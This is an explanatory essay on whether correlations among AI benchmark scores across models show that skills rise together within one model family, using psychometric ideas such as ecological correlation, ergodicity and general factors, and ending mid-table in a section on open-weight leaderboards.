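# Do AI skills rise together? Correlations across models compared with change within one model family

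## Two claims that are easily confused, and the arithmetic that separates them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers and outside testers use benchmarks to measure models on skills such as school mathematics, programming, general knowledge and finding security holes in software. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. A correlation of 1 between two benchmarks would mean that they put the models in the same order.

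Across models from many developers, those that score higher on one test tend to score higher on the others. This population claim is easily confused with the lineage claim, which is that when a developer makes a single line of models more capable, all of their skills improve. Anthropic made a claim of the second sort in July 2026, when it released Claude Opus 5. It wrote in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it had avoided training the model on cybersecurity tasks, and that the model improved substantially at them anyway "as a result of becoming more generally capable".

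Careful writers also confuse the two claims. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* explains the pattern in its data by saying that "models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once". That describes growth, but the data compare different models.

The difference matters because people who forecast dangerous AI often infer that a model that is more capable overall is also better at every skill that gives power, such as hacking, persuasion or long-range planning. The population claim alone does not justify that inference.

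### Models, releases and lineages

Developers build a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, they produce a base model by training a network to predict text from an enormous body of writing. In post-training, they tune the base model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or reward it for good answers (reinforcement learning). *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes this sequence for Opus 5, which Anthropic first trained on public and proprietary data and then fine-tuned to follow a written set of values. Anthropic has not disclosed the model's size, its architecture or the details of its data and methods. Without such details, outsiders often cannot tell which skills a developer was aiming at, and this matters a good deal for the lineage claim.

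The data, methods and targets make up the training recipe. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training, and a release is a model that the developer publishes. Testers sometimes get several checkpoints of what the public knows as one model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports one such case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete a simulated network attack that no model had finished before. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

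A lineage, or model family, is a series of models from one developer that share either a base model or a training recipe that the developer revises for each new model. It can be unclear where one family ends and another begins, because a developer can start again from a new base model but keep the old product name, and outsiders may never find out.

### From correlations to a general factor

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. To compute one, a researcher compares each model's distance above or below the average on test X with its distance above or below the average on test Y, checking whether the two tend to have the same sign and relative size. A rank correlation, like Epoch's, does the same with the models' ranks instead of their raw scores. These distances depend on which models are included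 in the average, and most of the confusion between the two claims comes from that choice.

A set of tests shows a positive manifold when every pair of tests correlates positively. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in human test scores in 1904, and it also appears in AI models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) treated model releases like people taking an intelligence test and found that all 28 pairs among 8 benchmarks correlated positively.

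Spearman's explanation was a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of what the tests have in common. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes the two extremes that a researcher can fit to AI scores. At one extreme, each benchmark measures its own ability, unrelated to the rest. At the other, one ability accounts for everything the tests share, and the rest is noise specific to each question. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a test "loads" on a factor when the fitted model gives the factor a significant positive weight for that test. Some work assumes a single dimension. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each AI model one capability number, while acknowledging that real capabilities probably depend on a range of skills.

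The usual stand-in for a general factor is the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance (a measure of how spread out scores are). Krakauer computed it for 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, and it captured 90% of the variance, compared with a typical 40 to 60% for human test batteries. The five weights were all between 0.44 and 0.46, so the component was close to a plain average of the standardised scores.

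A figure like 90% for the first component's share of the variance is mostly a more striking way to state the correlations between tests. If all pairs among $K$ tests correlate at the same value $r$, the first component captures a share of $(1 + (K-1)r)/K$. With five tests, 90% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.875, and the share would still be 20% if the tests were uncorrelated. Any doubt about what the correlations mean therefore applies fully to the share as well.

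Krakauer separates "psychometric g", the statistical regularity, from "psychological g", a single thing inside the head that causes it. Several theories of human intelligence accept the regularity but deny that it has a single cause. Similarly, a general factor across AI models summarises a table of scores but doesn't explain what happened to any one model in the table.

### How much the lineage claim can mean

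"Making a model more capable lifts all its skills" covers at least three statements of different strength.

1. No skill falls. Each release does at least as well as the last one on every test.
2. Every skill rises. Each release does better than the last one on every test, if only slightly.
3. Every skill rises by as much as the cross-model trend predicts.

The cross-model trend is the line drawn through a scatter plot of many models, with overall capability on one axis and the skill in question on the other. Suppose that across models, every 10 points on a general index go with 8 points on a hacking test. A lineage whose index rises by 10 and whose hacking score rises by 2 has improved on both, but its hacking score has risen by much less than the 8 points expected from the trend. If all the trend lines slope upwards, which is roughly what "positive manifold" means, a lineage that follows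 them as its index rises will improve at every skill, and therefore decline at none.

A forecaster who estimates a future model's hacking skill from its overall score needs the third statement, or something close to it. This statement is the hardest of the three to test because it compares sizes. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing scale for AI capability has trustworthy intervals, since a small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse, and the spacing of Epoch's combined index depends on modelling assumptions. Rescaling scores while keeping their order doesn't change whether a skill rose or fell, but it may change whether the skill rose "as much as" the trend predicts. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model family if one fitted a straight line to raw percentages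 and the other to a rescaled index.

### What a pooled correlation is made of

Suppose a release scores 60 on a test, the models in its family average 70, and all the models in the table average 50. The release is 10 points above the overall average and 10 points below its family's average. Its difference from the overall average equals the family's difference from the overall average plus the release's difference from the family's average: 60 − 50 = (70 − 50) + (60 − 70).

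*Intra-individual versus inter-individual correlation* (Hamaker and Hoekstra, 2025) uses the same split to explain how two psychological measures can correlate negatively over time within every person but positively across people. These results don't conflict, because the two correlations use distances from different averages.

The split leads to an exact formula. Every score in the table divides into a lineage part and a release part, on both tests. Within each lineage the release parts sum to zero, so over the whole table the lineage parts and the release parts do not correlate with each other. The covariance of the two tests (the average product of their distances from the mean) is therefore the covariance of the lineage averages plus the average covariance inside lineages. Dividing by the spread of each test turns covariances into correlations:

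$$r_{\text{total}} = h_X h_Y \, r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-h_X^2)(1-h_Y^2)} \; r_{\text{within}}$$

Here $r_{\text{total}}$ is the ordinary correlation over all rows of the table, $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between lineage averages, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation between the releases' deviations from their own lineage's average. The quantity $h_X^2$ is the share of the variance in test X scores that lies between lineages. It is near 1 if lineages differ greatly and releases within a lineage hardly differ, and near 0 in the opposite case.

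Hamaker (2024), in *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*, works this out for people measured on several occasions. Here, a lineage corresponds to a person and a release to an occasion. The relation is much older, and Robinson used a rearranged form of it on census data in 1950, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*.

We can imagine two AI industries. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume $h^2$ is the same for both tests, so the weights are $h^2$ and $1-h^2$.

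| | Families far apart, releases trade skills off | Families close together, skills rise in step |
|---|---|---|
| $h^2$, both tests | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| $r_{\text{between}}$ | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| $r_{\text{within}}$ | −0.3 | 0.97 |
| Part due to differences between lineages | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.050 |
| Part due to change within lineages | 0.1 × (−0.3) = −0.030 | 0.8 × 0.97 = 0.776 |
| $r_{\text{total}}$ | 0.83 | 0.83 |

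In the left-hand industry, some developers are much better than others at everything, perhaps because they have more money, but each developer's releases tend to gain on one test at the expense of the other. In the right-hand industry, the developers' averages on the two tests are barely correlated, but within each family the two skills rise almost perfectly together. A researcher who has only the pooled correlation of 0.83 cannot tell which industry produced it.

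The left-hand column contradicts "no skill falls". Two series of scores that never go down cannot correlate negatively, so a negative $r_{\text{within}}$ means that in at least one lineage some release did worse than its predecessor on one of the tests. The right-hand column supports the lineage claim better, though less than it appears to. If four successive releases score 40, 50, 60 and 70 in mathematics and 30, 31, 32 and 33 in coding, the correlation is 1, even though coding gained only three points while mathematics gained thirty. If the coding scores are instead 30, 45, 44 and 60, the correlation is still 0.94, even though coding fell at the third release. A high $r_{\text{within}}$ shows that two skills moved together on the whole, but not that the weaker one moved far or rose every time.

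### What the rows of an AI dataset are

Most AI datasets have one row per release, so OpenAI's models from several years appear in the same table as Google's and Meta's. The correlation across those rows is $r_{\text{total}}$, which mixes differences between developers with changes within each lineage. Taking one current model from each developer on a single date gives the cross-section in Hamaker's paper. It still includes the within-lineage part, because each model is ahead of or behind its developer's own average.

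It is hard to tell how the mixture divides in practice without grouping the rows by family. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.880 between capability and release date across 757 models, so time evidently accounts for much of the spread. Because the main developers have each released models over several years, this suggests the right-hand column of the table, where $h^2$ is low. The evidence is not conclusive, because some developers started late and some families ended early, and in those cases a difference in dates counts as a difference between families.

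Time also inflates the total correlation. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks covering long periods with sparse data show higher correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. Krakauer likewise points out that model releases are not independent draws from a population, and that early models are bad at everything while late ones are good at everything. Any two quantities that rise over the years will correlate across these models, even if they are unrelated.

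Hamaker notes that the weights in the formula add up to 1 only when $h^2$ is the same for both tests. In Hamaker's example, $h^2$ is 0.1 for one test and 0.9 for the other, the between-person correlation is 0.5, and the within-person correlation is 0.32. Each weight is then 0.3, and the total correlation is 0.246, lower than either of the other two. So a weak pooled correlation between coding and persuasion, for example, would be poor evidence that the two skills are separate, because one might vary mainly between developers and the other mainly between releases.

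$r_{\text{within}}$ also pools all the lineages, so it may not match the correlation in any one of them. In Hamaker's example, half the people have a within-person correlation of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. The average is 0.5, but the pooled within-person correlation is 0.32 because the second group's scores vary more and so carry more weight. Estimating the correlation within one model family therefore requires data from that family.

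When a model family has only a few releases, their average still contains some of the release-to-release movement. *Observed Correlations between Person-means Depend on Within-person Correlations* (2024) concerns this problem. With three releases per family, a third of the within-family covariance ends up in the covariance of the averages, assuming the releases deviate independently. The formula remains exact for the observed averages, but those averages are a noisier measure of lasting differences between developers than they appear to be.

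This distinction would not matter if AI development were an ergodic process. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025) explain in *Ergodicity in psychology* that results carry over from a population to an individual when the process is ergodic, which requires two things. The process must be stationary, with the same averages, variances and correlations at all times, and every individual must share the same statistical properties. They note that developmental processes fail the first condition by their nature. An AI lineage is a clear case of development, since developers intend each release to score differently from the last. The second condition looks doubtful too, because developers use different data and aim at different customers.

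### Moving together and causing each other to move

Even if a researcher sorted the rows by family and found an $r_{\text{within}}$ of 0.97, that would not show that improving one skill improves another. A developer may train every skill at every release, with new mathematics problems for mathematics, programming exercises for coding, and conversations for writing. All three scores would then rise together even if the mathematics problems did nothing for writing.

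Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, illustrate the general problem with talkativeness and happiness. A diary study might show that a person is happier on days when they talk more. But parties make people both talkative and happy, so the pattern could appear even if talking had no effect on mood. Following one person over time rules out explanations that are fixed for that person, such as their upbringing, but not those that change from day to day, such as parties. For an AI lineage, the fixed features might include the developer's location or its founding staff. The most obvious explanations, such as computing budget, data, staff numbers and the skills the company has chosen to work on that year, all change over time and so are not ruled out.

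Three quantities need to be distinguished. The correlation between lineages reflects how developers differ. Covariation within a lineage describes how skills change together over time. The intervention effect is the change in each skill that results from one deliberate change to a given model, with everything else held fixed. When the change targets one skill and another improves, that is transfer. The strongest reading of the lineage claim is that capability is a single thing and raising it improves every skill. This is a claim about transfer, and only intervention effects provide direct evidence about it.

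AI researchers can compare the same model with and without an intervention, which psychologists can't do with a person. Rohrer and Murayama point out that nobody can observe an effect on an individual person, because someone who was talkative today can't also be observed being quiet on the same day. Experiments on people therefore estimate an average effect over many individuals. A developer can copy a checkpoint, train one copy with a certain block of data and the other without it, and test both. The results are still subject to random variation between training runs, and the experiment is expensive for a large model.

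If Anthropic did keep cybersecurity tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training, direct practice cannot explain its improvement in cybersecurity, and the case is better evidence of transfer than a rising score alone. It is still weaker evidence than an experiment, because many things changed between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and the company has not said which of them caused the improvement. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* attributes the security skills of another Anthropic model to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Finding flaws in programs is closely related to writing programs, so "more generally capable" could mean, in part, "better at a related skill". Anthropic is more guarded in the system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, than in its announcement, and writes only that any such skill "likely reflects general capability gains".

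Two models can be nearly equal on one security skill and far apart on another. Quartz (2026) reports that Opus 5 found vulnerabilities in 79.4% of Anthropic's tests, against 80% for the company's stronger Mythos 5, but turned them into working attacks in only 4 cases, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Because this compares two models, it does not show how either skill grew.

Anthropic has also tried to reduce a skill. When it released Opus 4.7, an earlier model in the same family, it disclosed that it had experimented during training with efforts to "differentially reduce" cybersecurity capabilities, ITPro reported. The Decoder described a big leap in coding at the same release. Whether or not the efforts worked, the relation between coding and hacking scores across the Opus series now partly reflects Anthropic's intentions. To measure how much hacking skill improves with coding skill when no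 one targets it, someone would have to train two copies of one Opus checkpoint that differ only in their coding data, then test both on hacking.

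## People: group correlations and change within one person

Sociologists faced a version of this problem decades before anyone compared AI models. They often had figures for districts but not for individuals, so they correlated the district figures to learn how individuals behave. Robinson listed well-known studies of voting, delinquency, school attendance and birth rates that used this method. The 1930 US census made it possible to check the method, because its tables allow researchers to calculate correlations across both districts and individuals for the same people.

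### Illiteracy in 1930

The tables cover 97 million people aged ten and over. About 16% of the Black Americans among them were illiterate, compared with just under 3% of the white Americans. With each person as one data point, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate is 0.203. Robinson then recomputed the correlation with each of the 48 states as one data point, using the percentage Black and the percentage illiterate, and did the same for the Census Bureau's nine geographic divisions. The second row gives the corresponding correlations between being foreign-born and being illiterate.

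| Correlation of illiteracy with | 9 divisions | 48 states | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.946 | 0.773 | 0.203 |
| Foreign birth | −0.619 | −0.526 | 0.118 |

The place-level figures in the first row overstate a real relation, and those in the second row have the wrong sign. About 10% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the United States, yet places with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy.

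New England shows why the correlation across divisions can differ from the correlation across individuals. It had 6.7 million people in the tables, of whom 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. Those totals put New England at 1.1% and 3.6% on the scatter plot, but they don't determine how many people were both Black and illiterate. The actual number was about 4,000, but any number from zero to 76,000 would fit the same totals. The individual correlation depends on this overlap, which the totals don't determine in any division.

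To see how a sign can change, imagine a country with two regions of equal population.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants, share of population | 20% | 2% |
| Illiterate among immigrants | 8% | 12% |
| Illiterate among natives | 1% | 7% |
| Illiterate overall | 2.4% | 7.1% |

Immigrants are less literate than natives in both regions and in the country as a whole, where 8.4% of immigrants and 4.3% of natives are illiterate. But the region with more immigrants has less illiteracy, because immigrants settled where more of the natives could read. Something similar happened in the United States, where most immigrants lived outside the South and illiteracy was highest in the South.

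Robinson also observed that the correlations grow as the areas get larger, as they do here from states to divisions. Averaging over more people cancels out individual circumstances and leaves whatever the people in an area share. The correlation across places is usually higher than the correlation across individuals. This is true whenever the correlation within areas is no larger than the correlation in the whole population, and Robinson knew of no evidence that the correlation within areas was ever larger.

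That reassurance doesn't extend to model families, because the releases in one family can span several years of rapid progress, while residents of one district resemble each other more than residents of the whole country do. In the second of the two imaginary industries, the correlation was 0.97 within families and 0.25 between family averages, so a researcher who averaged by family would have missed most of the relation. For AI models, nobody can know in advance whether family averages will overstate or understate the correlation.

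### One person at many times

A model family changes from release to release, so studying one is more like measuring the same person repeatedly than like taking a census, which counts each person once.

Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) introduce the problem in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* with Hamaker's example of typing. People who type fast make fewer errors than people who type slowly, since they have more experience. But any one typist makes more errors when typing faster than usual. A manager who knew only the first fact might tell the staff to type faster, which would lead to more errors. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, attribute the reversal to a third variable, typing ability. Ability differs a great deal between people, so it dominates the comparison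 across typists. It hardly changes in an afternoon, so it has little effect on how one typist's errors vary with speed over that time.

In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar argued that psychologists should routinely expect such mismatches. In *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, Molenaar and Campbell (2009) restate his argument that analyses of differences between people apply to a single person only if the process is ergodic, which is rare. This means that everyone follows the same process and its statistics stay constant over time. In *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, Borsboom (2009) repeats an example of how strict this condition is. If IQ were ergodic and 20% of people scored above 115, every person would have to score above 115 on 20% of occasions.

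In a 1997 simulation, which Borsboom also describes, Molenaar and colleagues generated scores over time for people with different factor structures. One person's scores depended on a single factor, another's on two, and so on up to four. A single general factor fitted the differences between these people well, even though it was the wrong description of most of them. This can happen because differences between people partly reflect their average levels, which can line up along one dimension however each person's scores vary around their own average. The reverse is also possible, where one factor describes the changes within every person but the differences between people have a complicated structure.

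The two structures can still match when ergodicity fails. Borsboom conjectures that the number of factors and the tests' loadings on them will carry over to individuals under two weaker conditions: everyone's scores depend on the factors in the same way, and people's average scores differ only because their factor levels differ. Growth violates ergodicity but neither of these conditions, so a model family could still improve along the same dimension that separates models from one another, though this has to be tested with data.

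### How much individuals differ

Fisher and colleagues measured how much correlations across people differ from correlations within one person for mood, anxiety and heart rate, using six existing datasets with repeated measurements. In the first dataset, 78 people, 43 of them with an anxiety disorder or depression, rated their feelings four times a day for 30 days. The researchers arranged the ratings in a grid with one column per person and one row per occasion. Correlations down a column describe one person over time, and correlations along a row describe different people on one occasion. Both kinds of correlation come from the same grid, so a difference in questionnaires or participants can't explain a difference in results.

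Across people, depressed mood and worry correlated at 0.71. Within individuals, the correlation averaged 0.40 and varied from −0.11 to 0.89 from person to person. The researchers made nine such comparisons across the six datasets, and the average within-person correlation roughly matched the between-person one in four of them.

The best-known figure from the study is that the variance was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups. For the correlations, however, these are ratios of standard deviations, not variances, and they range from 2.09 to 4. They measure how much the correlation varies from person to person relative to how much it varies from one cross-section to the next. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because each cross-section contains largely the same people as the last, so the correlation should change little between them.

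Still, people differ in how their moods move together by more than chance can explain. With about 130 independent ratings per person, sampling error alone would make correlations around 0.40 vary with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The observed standard deviation for the correlation between mood and worry was 0.22, and it was still 0.21 after the researchers removed the carry-over from one rating to the next. If model families differ as much, an average over twenty of them will be a poor guide to any other family.

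### What a general factor leaves open

None of those datasets measured cognitive skill. In human intelligence, the general factor across people is one of the best-established findings in psychology. Researchers disagree about what produces it, and at least three explanations are consistent with it.

The first explanation is a single cause in each person. Spearman thought of it as mental energy, and people with more of it would do better on every test. The second is mutualism, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006. In their theory, distinct mental processes help one another grow, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books, which adds to general knowledge. Borsboom stresses that general intelligence plays no part in the theory's description of how a person's scores come about. The third is a cause outside the person, such as schooling. Good schools teach both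 reading and arithmetic well and poor schools teach both badly, so the two skills correlate across pupils even though neither helps the other and no common cause within the pupil produces both.

A stripped-down version of mutualism with two skills shows what is at stake. Let a person's skills settle at

$$x = a + m\,y, \qquad y = b + m\,x$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the person's separate endowments for the two skills and $m$ is the help that each skill gives the other. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ vary equally across people and are unrelated. The skills will nevertheless correlate, at $2m/(1+m^2)$. With $m = 0.3$ the correlation is 0.55, although nothing in the model is general.

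Now suppose a teacher improves one person's first skill by raising $a$. For every point that $x$ gains, $y$ gains $m$, or 0.3 points. The trend across people predicts 0.55 points, because a high $x$ often comes partly from a high endowment for $y$, which the teacher has not changed. So even though the skills help each other in this model, a forecaster who relied on the trend would predict nearly twice the actual gain in $y$.

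The other two accounts predict the same table of positive correlations as the first, but different effects from the same lesson. If a single cause produces the correlations, the lesson improves the second skill only if it raises that cause, which drilling one test may not do. If schools produce them, teaching arithmetic does not improve reading.

Borsboom argues against the single cause, at least as a description of individuals. Children's cognitive development often jumps when they grasp a new rule, which fits badly with a smooth rise along one scale. Defenders of the general factor have not always been clear about whether it exists within a single person. Arthur Jensen, one of the most prominent, wrote that it could never have been discovered by studying one person, but he also described an individual's *g* as a cause of their later success at work.

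Change across generations raises the same difficulty. Average IQ scores have risen from one generation to the next, a pattern called the Flynn effect, which Borsboom and Haslbeck count among the robust findings about intelligence. This rise doesn't by itself show that the general factor has grown, because correlations don't depend on averages. If everyone in a new generation scored ten points higher on one test and no higher on another, every correlation within that generation would be the same as before, and so would the general factor extracted from them. To find out whether the factor itself has risen, researchers have to compare the gains test by test and check whether they are larger on tests with higher loadings. Successive generations of AI models need the same check, because a strong first component in each year's models doesn't show that the general factor has risen from year to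 year.

### One mind on a hundred days

Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, looked for the general factor within individuals. Over roughly six months, 101 adults aged 20 to 31 each took nine tasks on about 100 days. Three tasks measured perceptual speed, three episodic memory (recalling lists and positions) and three working memory (holding and updating information). The researchers correlated the nine tasks across days for each person, then compared these correlations with the correlations across people on the same tasks before the daily sessions began.

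The structure within each person differed from the structure across people. The researchers measured how evenly the nine tasks contribute to the first component with an index that reaches its maximum of 3 when all contribute equally and falls when some contribute little or in the opposite direction. The index was 2.93 across people. Within people it averaged 2.08, and it fell to 1.06 once the researchers removed each person's long-term trend. Perceptual speed loaded 0.27 on the general factor across people and −0.06 within people with the trend removed.

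They also tried using the between-person correlations to predict how someone would do on one task that day, given how they did on the other eight relative to their own usual level. With the trend removed, the correlations predicted no better than the person's own average for almost all tasks.

This is strong evidence that we can infer little about one person's daily ups and downs from a general factor across people, but it is weaker evidence about growth. Someone may concentrate on one task on Monday and another on Tuesday, which produces a negative correlation from day to day, and still improve at both over six months. Schmiedek and colleagues raise this possibility. Such a study could also miss a stable general ability, because an ability that doesn't change during the study can't make scores move together, however much it contributes to the differences between people.

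The figure of 2.08, which includes the trend, is more relevant to AI models because nearly all the change within a model family is trend. But the participants practised all nine tasks at every session, so some common improvement was likely even if practice on one task didn't help with another. The study can't separate the effect of practising each task from any benefit carried over from the others. A chart of rising benchmark scores has the same limitation when the developer trains every skill at once.

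Practice also changed what the tasks measured. Working memory in one version of the tasks correlated at 0.96 with reasoning on a standard intelligence test before the daily sessions, and at 0.51 afterwards. The participants had presumably learned ways of doing these tasks that were less useful elsewhere.

### When group data can correct a theory of the individual

Borsboom and Haslbeck accept Molenaar's argument about statistics but think psychologists can draw too pessimistic a conclusion from it. Researchers learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing smokers with non-smokers, even though cancer develops in individuals. Borsboom and Haslbeck suggest that a researcher write down a formal model of how an individual works instead of inferring the individual's structure directly from group data. The researcher would then simulate many individuals who differ in specified ways and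 compare the simulated population with the real one, since a mismatch would mean that something in the model is wrong.

Their main example is a computational model of panic disorder. In the model, bodily arousal makes a person feel threatened, which raises arousal further, and this loop can escalate into a panic attack. An early version implied that people who have panic attacks always develop persistent worry and avoidance too. A large population survey showed that some people have occasional attacks and no further symptoms. The modellers used this comparison between people to correct their theory of what happens within one person, adding a component for the person's belief in being able to cope without fleeing.

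The reply succeeds, but it supports weaker conclusions than AI forecasters want. Group data can rule out some theories and still be consistent with several others. The positive correlations between AI benchmarks count against some simple theories, such as one in which all developers have equal resources and every gain in one skill reduces another. But if developers' resources differ enough, the correlations can be positive even with that trade-off. The correlations also don't show whether skills rise together because they share a cause, because they improve each other, or because developers train each one separately. Distinguishing these three explanations would require a model of how training changes skills that makes different predictions for each.

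### Where AI models differ from people

A general factor across AI models raises the same three possibilities as a general factor across people. Borsboom compares personality to cars, and the comparison also suits AI models because they too are manufactured. An observer who surveys many cars may find that "sportiness" summarises how they differ, with sporty cars having more cylinders and fewer seats. But sportiness is not a component of any car, and removing a car's back seats won't add a cylinder.

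Repeated testing poses different practical problems for models than for people. Schmiedek's participants learned from the tests, but a model's weights stay fixed when it answers questions, so a tester can give it thousands without improving its performance. The developer may still train the next release on similar questions, and then a benchmark can stop measuring the same skill, much as the working memory tasks did. A released model's answers vary with chance and with the wording of the question, but it doesn't tire or lose interest over six months. Lasting differences between two checkpoints come from what the developer did in between.

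A person is plainly the same individual in March and in September, but which models belong to one family is partly a matter of convention.

The largest advantage is that developers can run the copying experiment described earlier. In the two-skill example, $m$ can't be estimated from the correlations, but a developer could estimate it by training a copy on mathematics and measuring how much its coding improves. A second experiment could train a copy on coding and test its mathematics. The results might well differ, since mathematics could help coding more than coding helps mathematics. A correlation between the two skills can't show this difference because it is the same in both directions.

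## Open-weight models on a public leaderboard: common ancestors and common training

Research on populations of models needs a large sample, and most of the models that outsiders can test in large numbers are open-weight. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone can download the model, tune it further and publish the result as a new one. Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, has given thousands of them the same tests and published the scores as a leaderboard.

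### One factor or three

Two early studies of this kind, from 2023 and 2024, tested models that are now long out of date. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face and kept 591 that seemed distinct enough to count separately. It compared their scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and everyday reasoning. All the tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. The models were weak by current standards, averaging 18% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

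Nine of the battery's 12 tests used questions from a single multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU, so the battery was less varied than it might appear, and a common format can make scores rise and fall together. Tests of similar skills also weren't consistently more correlated than tests of different ones. Scores on European history and on health knowledge correlated at 0.94, while the lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions. Those sets were short, with 51 and 41 questions, so chance affected their scores more, but correcting for that would raise the correlation only to about 0.44.

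Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. A test of intelligence should pose new problems, but a model may score well because it was trained on similar ones. They add that current systems often fail to apply what they have learned to new cases, and that their battery had no spatial tests, which a broad measure of intelligence would include. If the factor reflects achievement, it measures how much and how well developers have trained their models, and we should expect better-trained models to do better in most subjects.

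Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) reached a different description in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, using 29 models and 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The researchers extracted three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). Language modelling here means predicting text, as in pretraining. The three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly, as the researchers expected with so few models, but a second, Bayesian analysis gave much the same three groups.

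The two results conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues used a method that divides the shared variance among several factors and allows those factors to correlate, and the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. Their 27 tasks correlate at 0.56 on average, so the first principal component would capture at least 58% of the variance, and a researcher looking for one dimension could have reported a strong one. The choice of tasks also matters. Ilić and Gignac had no tests of raw text prediction, which formed the factor least related to the rest in Burnell and colleagues' study.

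Instruction tuning (post-training on requests and suitable answers) correlated at +0.44 with the reasoning factor and −0.50 with the language modelling factor. Burnell and colleagues conclude that a change that improves one ability might impair another. That may be true, but only eight of the 29 models were instruction-tuned, and five of those were versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT. The two smallest InstructGPT models have by far the lowest language modelling scores in the sample, so the negative correlation may reflect that model family more than instruction tuning.

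### Related models counted as separate ones

Pseudo-replication means counting related observations as if they were independent. Of the 29 models in that sample, 21 came from just three companies (OpenAI, Cohere and AI21). The problem is larger on Hugging Face, because anyone can easily make a new model from an existing one. A user can fine-tune a base model, merge two models by combining their weights, or quantise a model by storing its weights at lower precision. *AI Cartography*, an analysis of more than 4,000 models on the leaderboard, notes that many entries are derivatives of this kind, built from a small number of base architectures.

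Related models make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose that each family has $m$ members and that the scores of any two members correlate at $\rho$. Then $n$ rows carry about as much information about an average score as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent rows would. With 4,000 models in 100 families of 40, and $\rho = 0.8$, that comes to 124. Related models can also bias the estimate itself, because the base models that people copied most get the most weight in every correlation.

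However, copies don't necessarily raise a correlation. Duplicating every model in a table ten times would leave all the correlations the same. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results from 591 models, 1,599 models and 2,415 models, so near-duplicates probably did not produce their positive manifold. But they selected the 591 by comparing names and parameter counts, so two fine-tunes of the same base model would both have stayed in the sample if their names were different enough.

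Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for similarity in the models' mistakes instead. They measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both got it wrong. Pairs among 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard did so 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Pairs among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

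On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was 7.6 percentage points higher for pairs with the same base architecture and 6.6 points higher for pairs from the same company, after adjusting for accuracy and other features. Public information doesn't reveal every connection. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between them.

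More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Similar training data could explain this, but so could the questions, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. And where the answer key is mistaken, two good models may both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

Shared mistakes show that the 349 models amount to fewer than 349 independent cases, and that sorting models by company or architecture won't identify all the related ones. They don't show that the correlation between mathematics and reading scores is spurious, because they are similarities between models, and a positive manifold is a pattern of positive correlations between tests.

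### How a shared recipe makes two skills correlate

Models with no common ancestor can still share much of their training. Developers collect text from many of the same parts of the web. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, for example, both learned from a public text collection called the Pile. They have the two highest scores on Burnell and colleagues' language modelling factor, which is defined mainly by four tests, including one on predicting text from the Pile. Developers also train models on other models' answers. In 2023, Stanford researchers made Alpaca by tuning Meta's LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model. Because developers compete on the same few benchmarks, many also choose training data that suits those benchmarks.

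Suppose a popular bundle of training data contains mathematics problems and examples of following instructions. The problems add 20 points to a model's mathematics score, the examples add 20 points to its instruction-following score, and neither has any other effect. Eight models, four of them trained on the bundle, take both tests. Each cell gives one model's mathematics score followed by its instruction-following score.

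| | First model | Second model | Third model | Fourth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the bundle | 20, 30 | 20, 40 | 30, 30 | 30, 40 |
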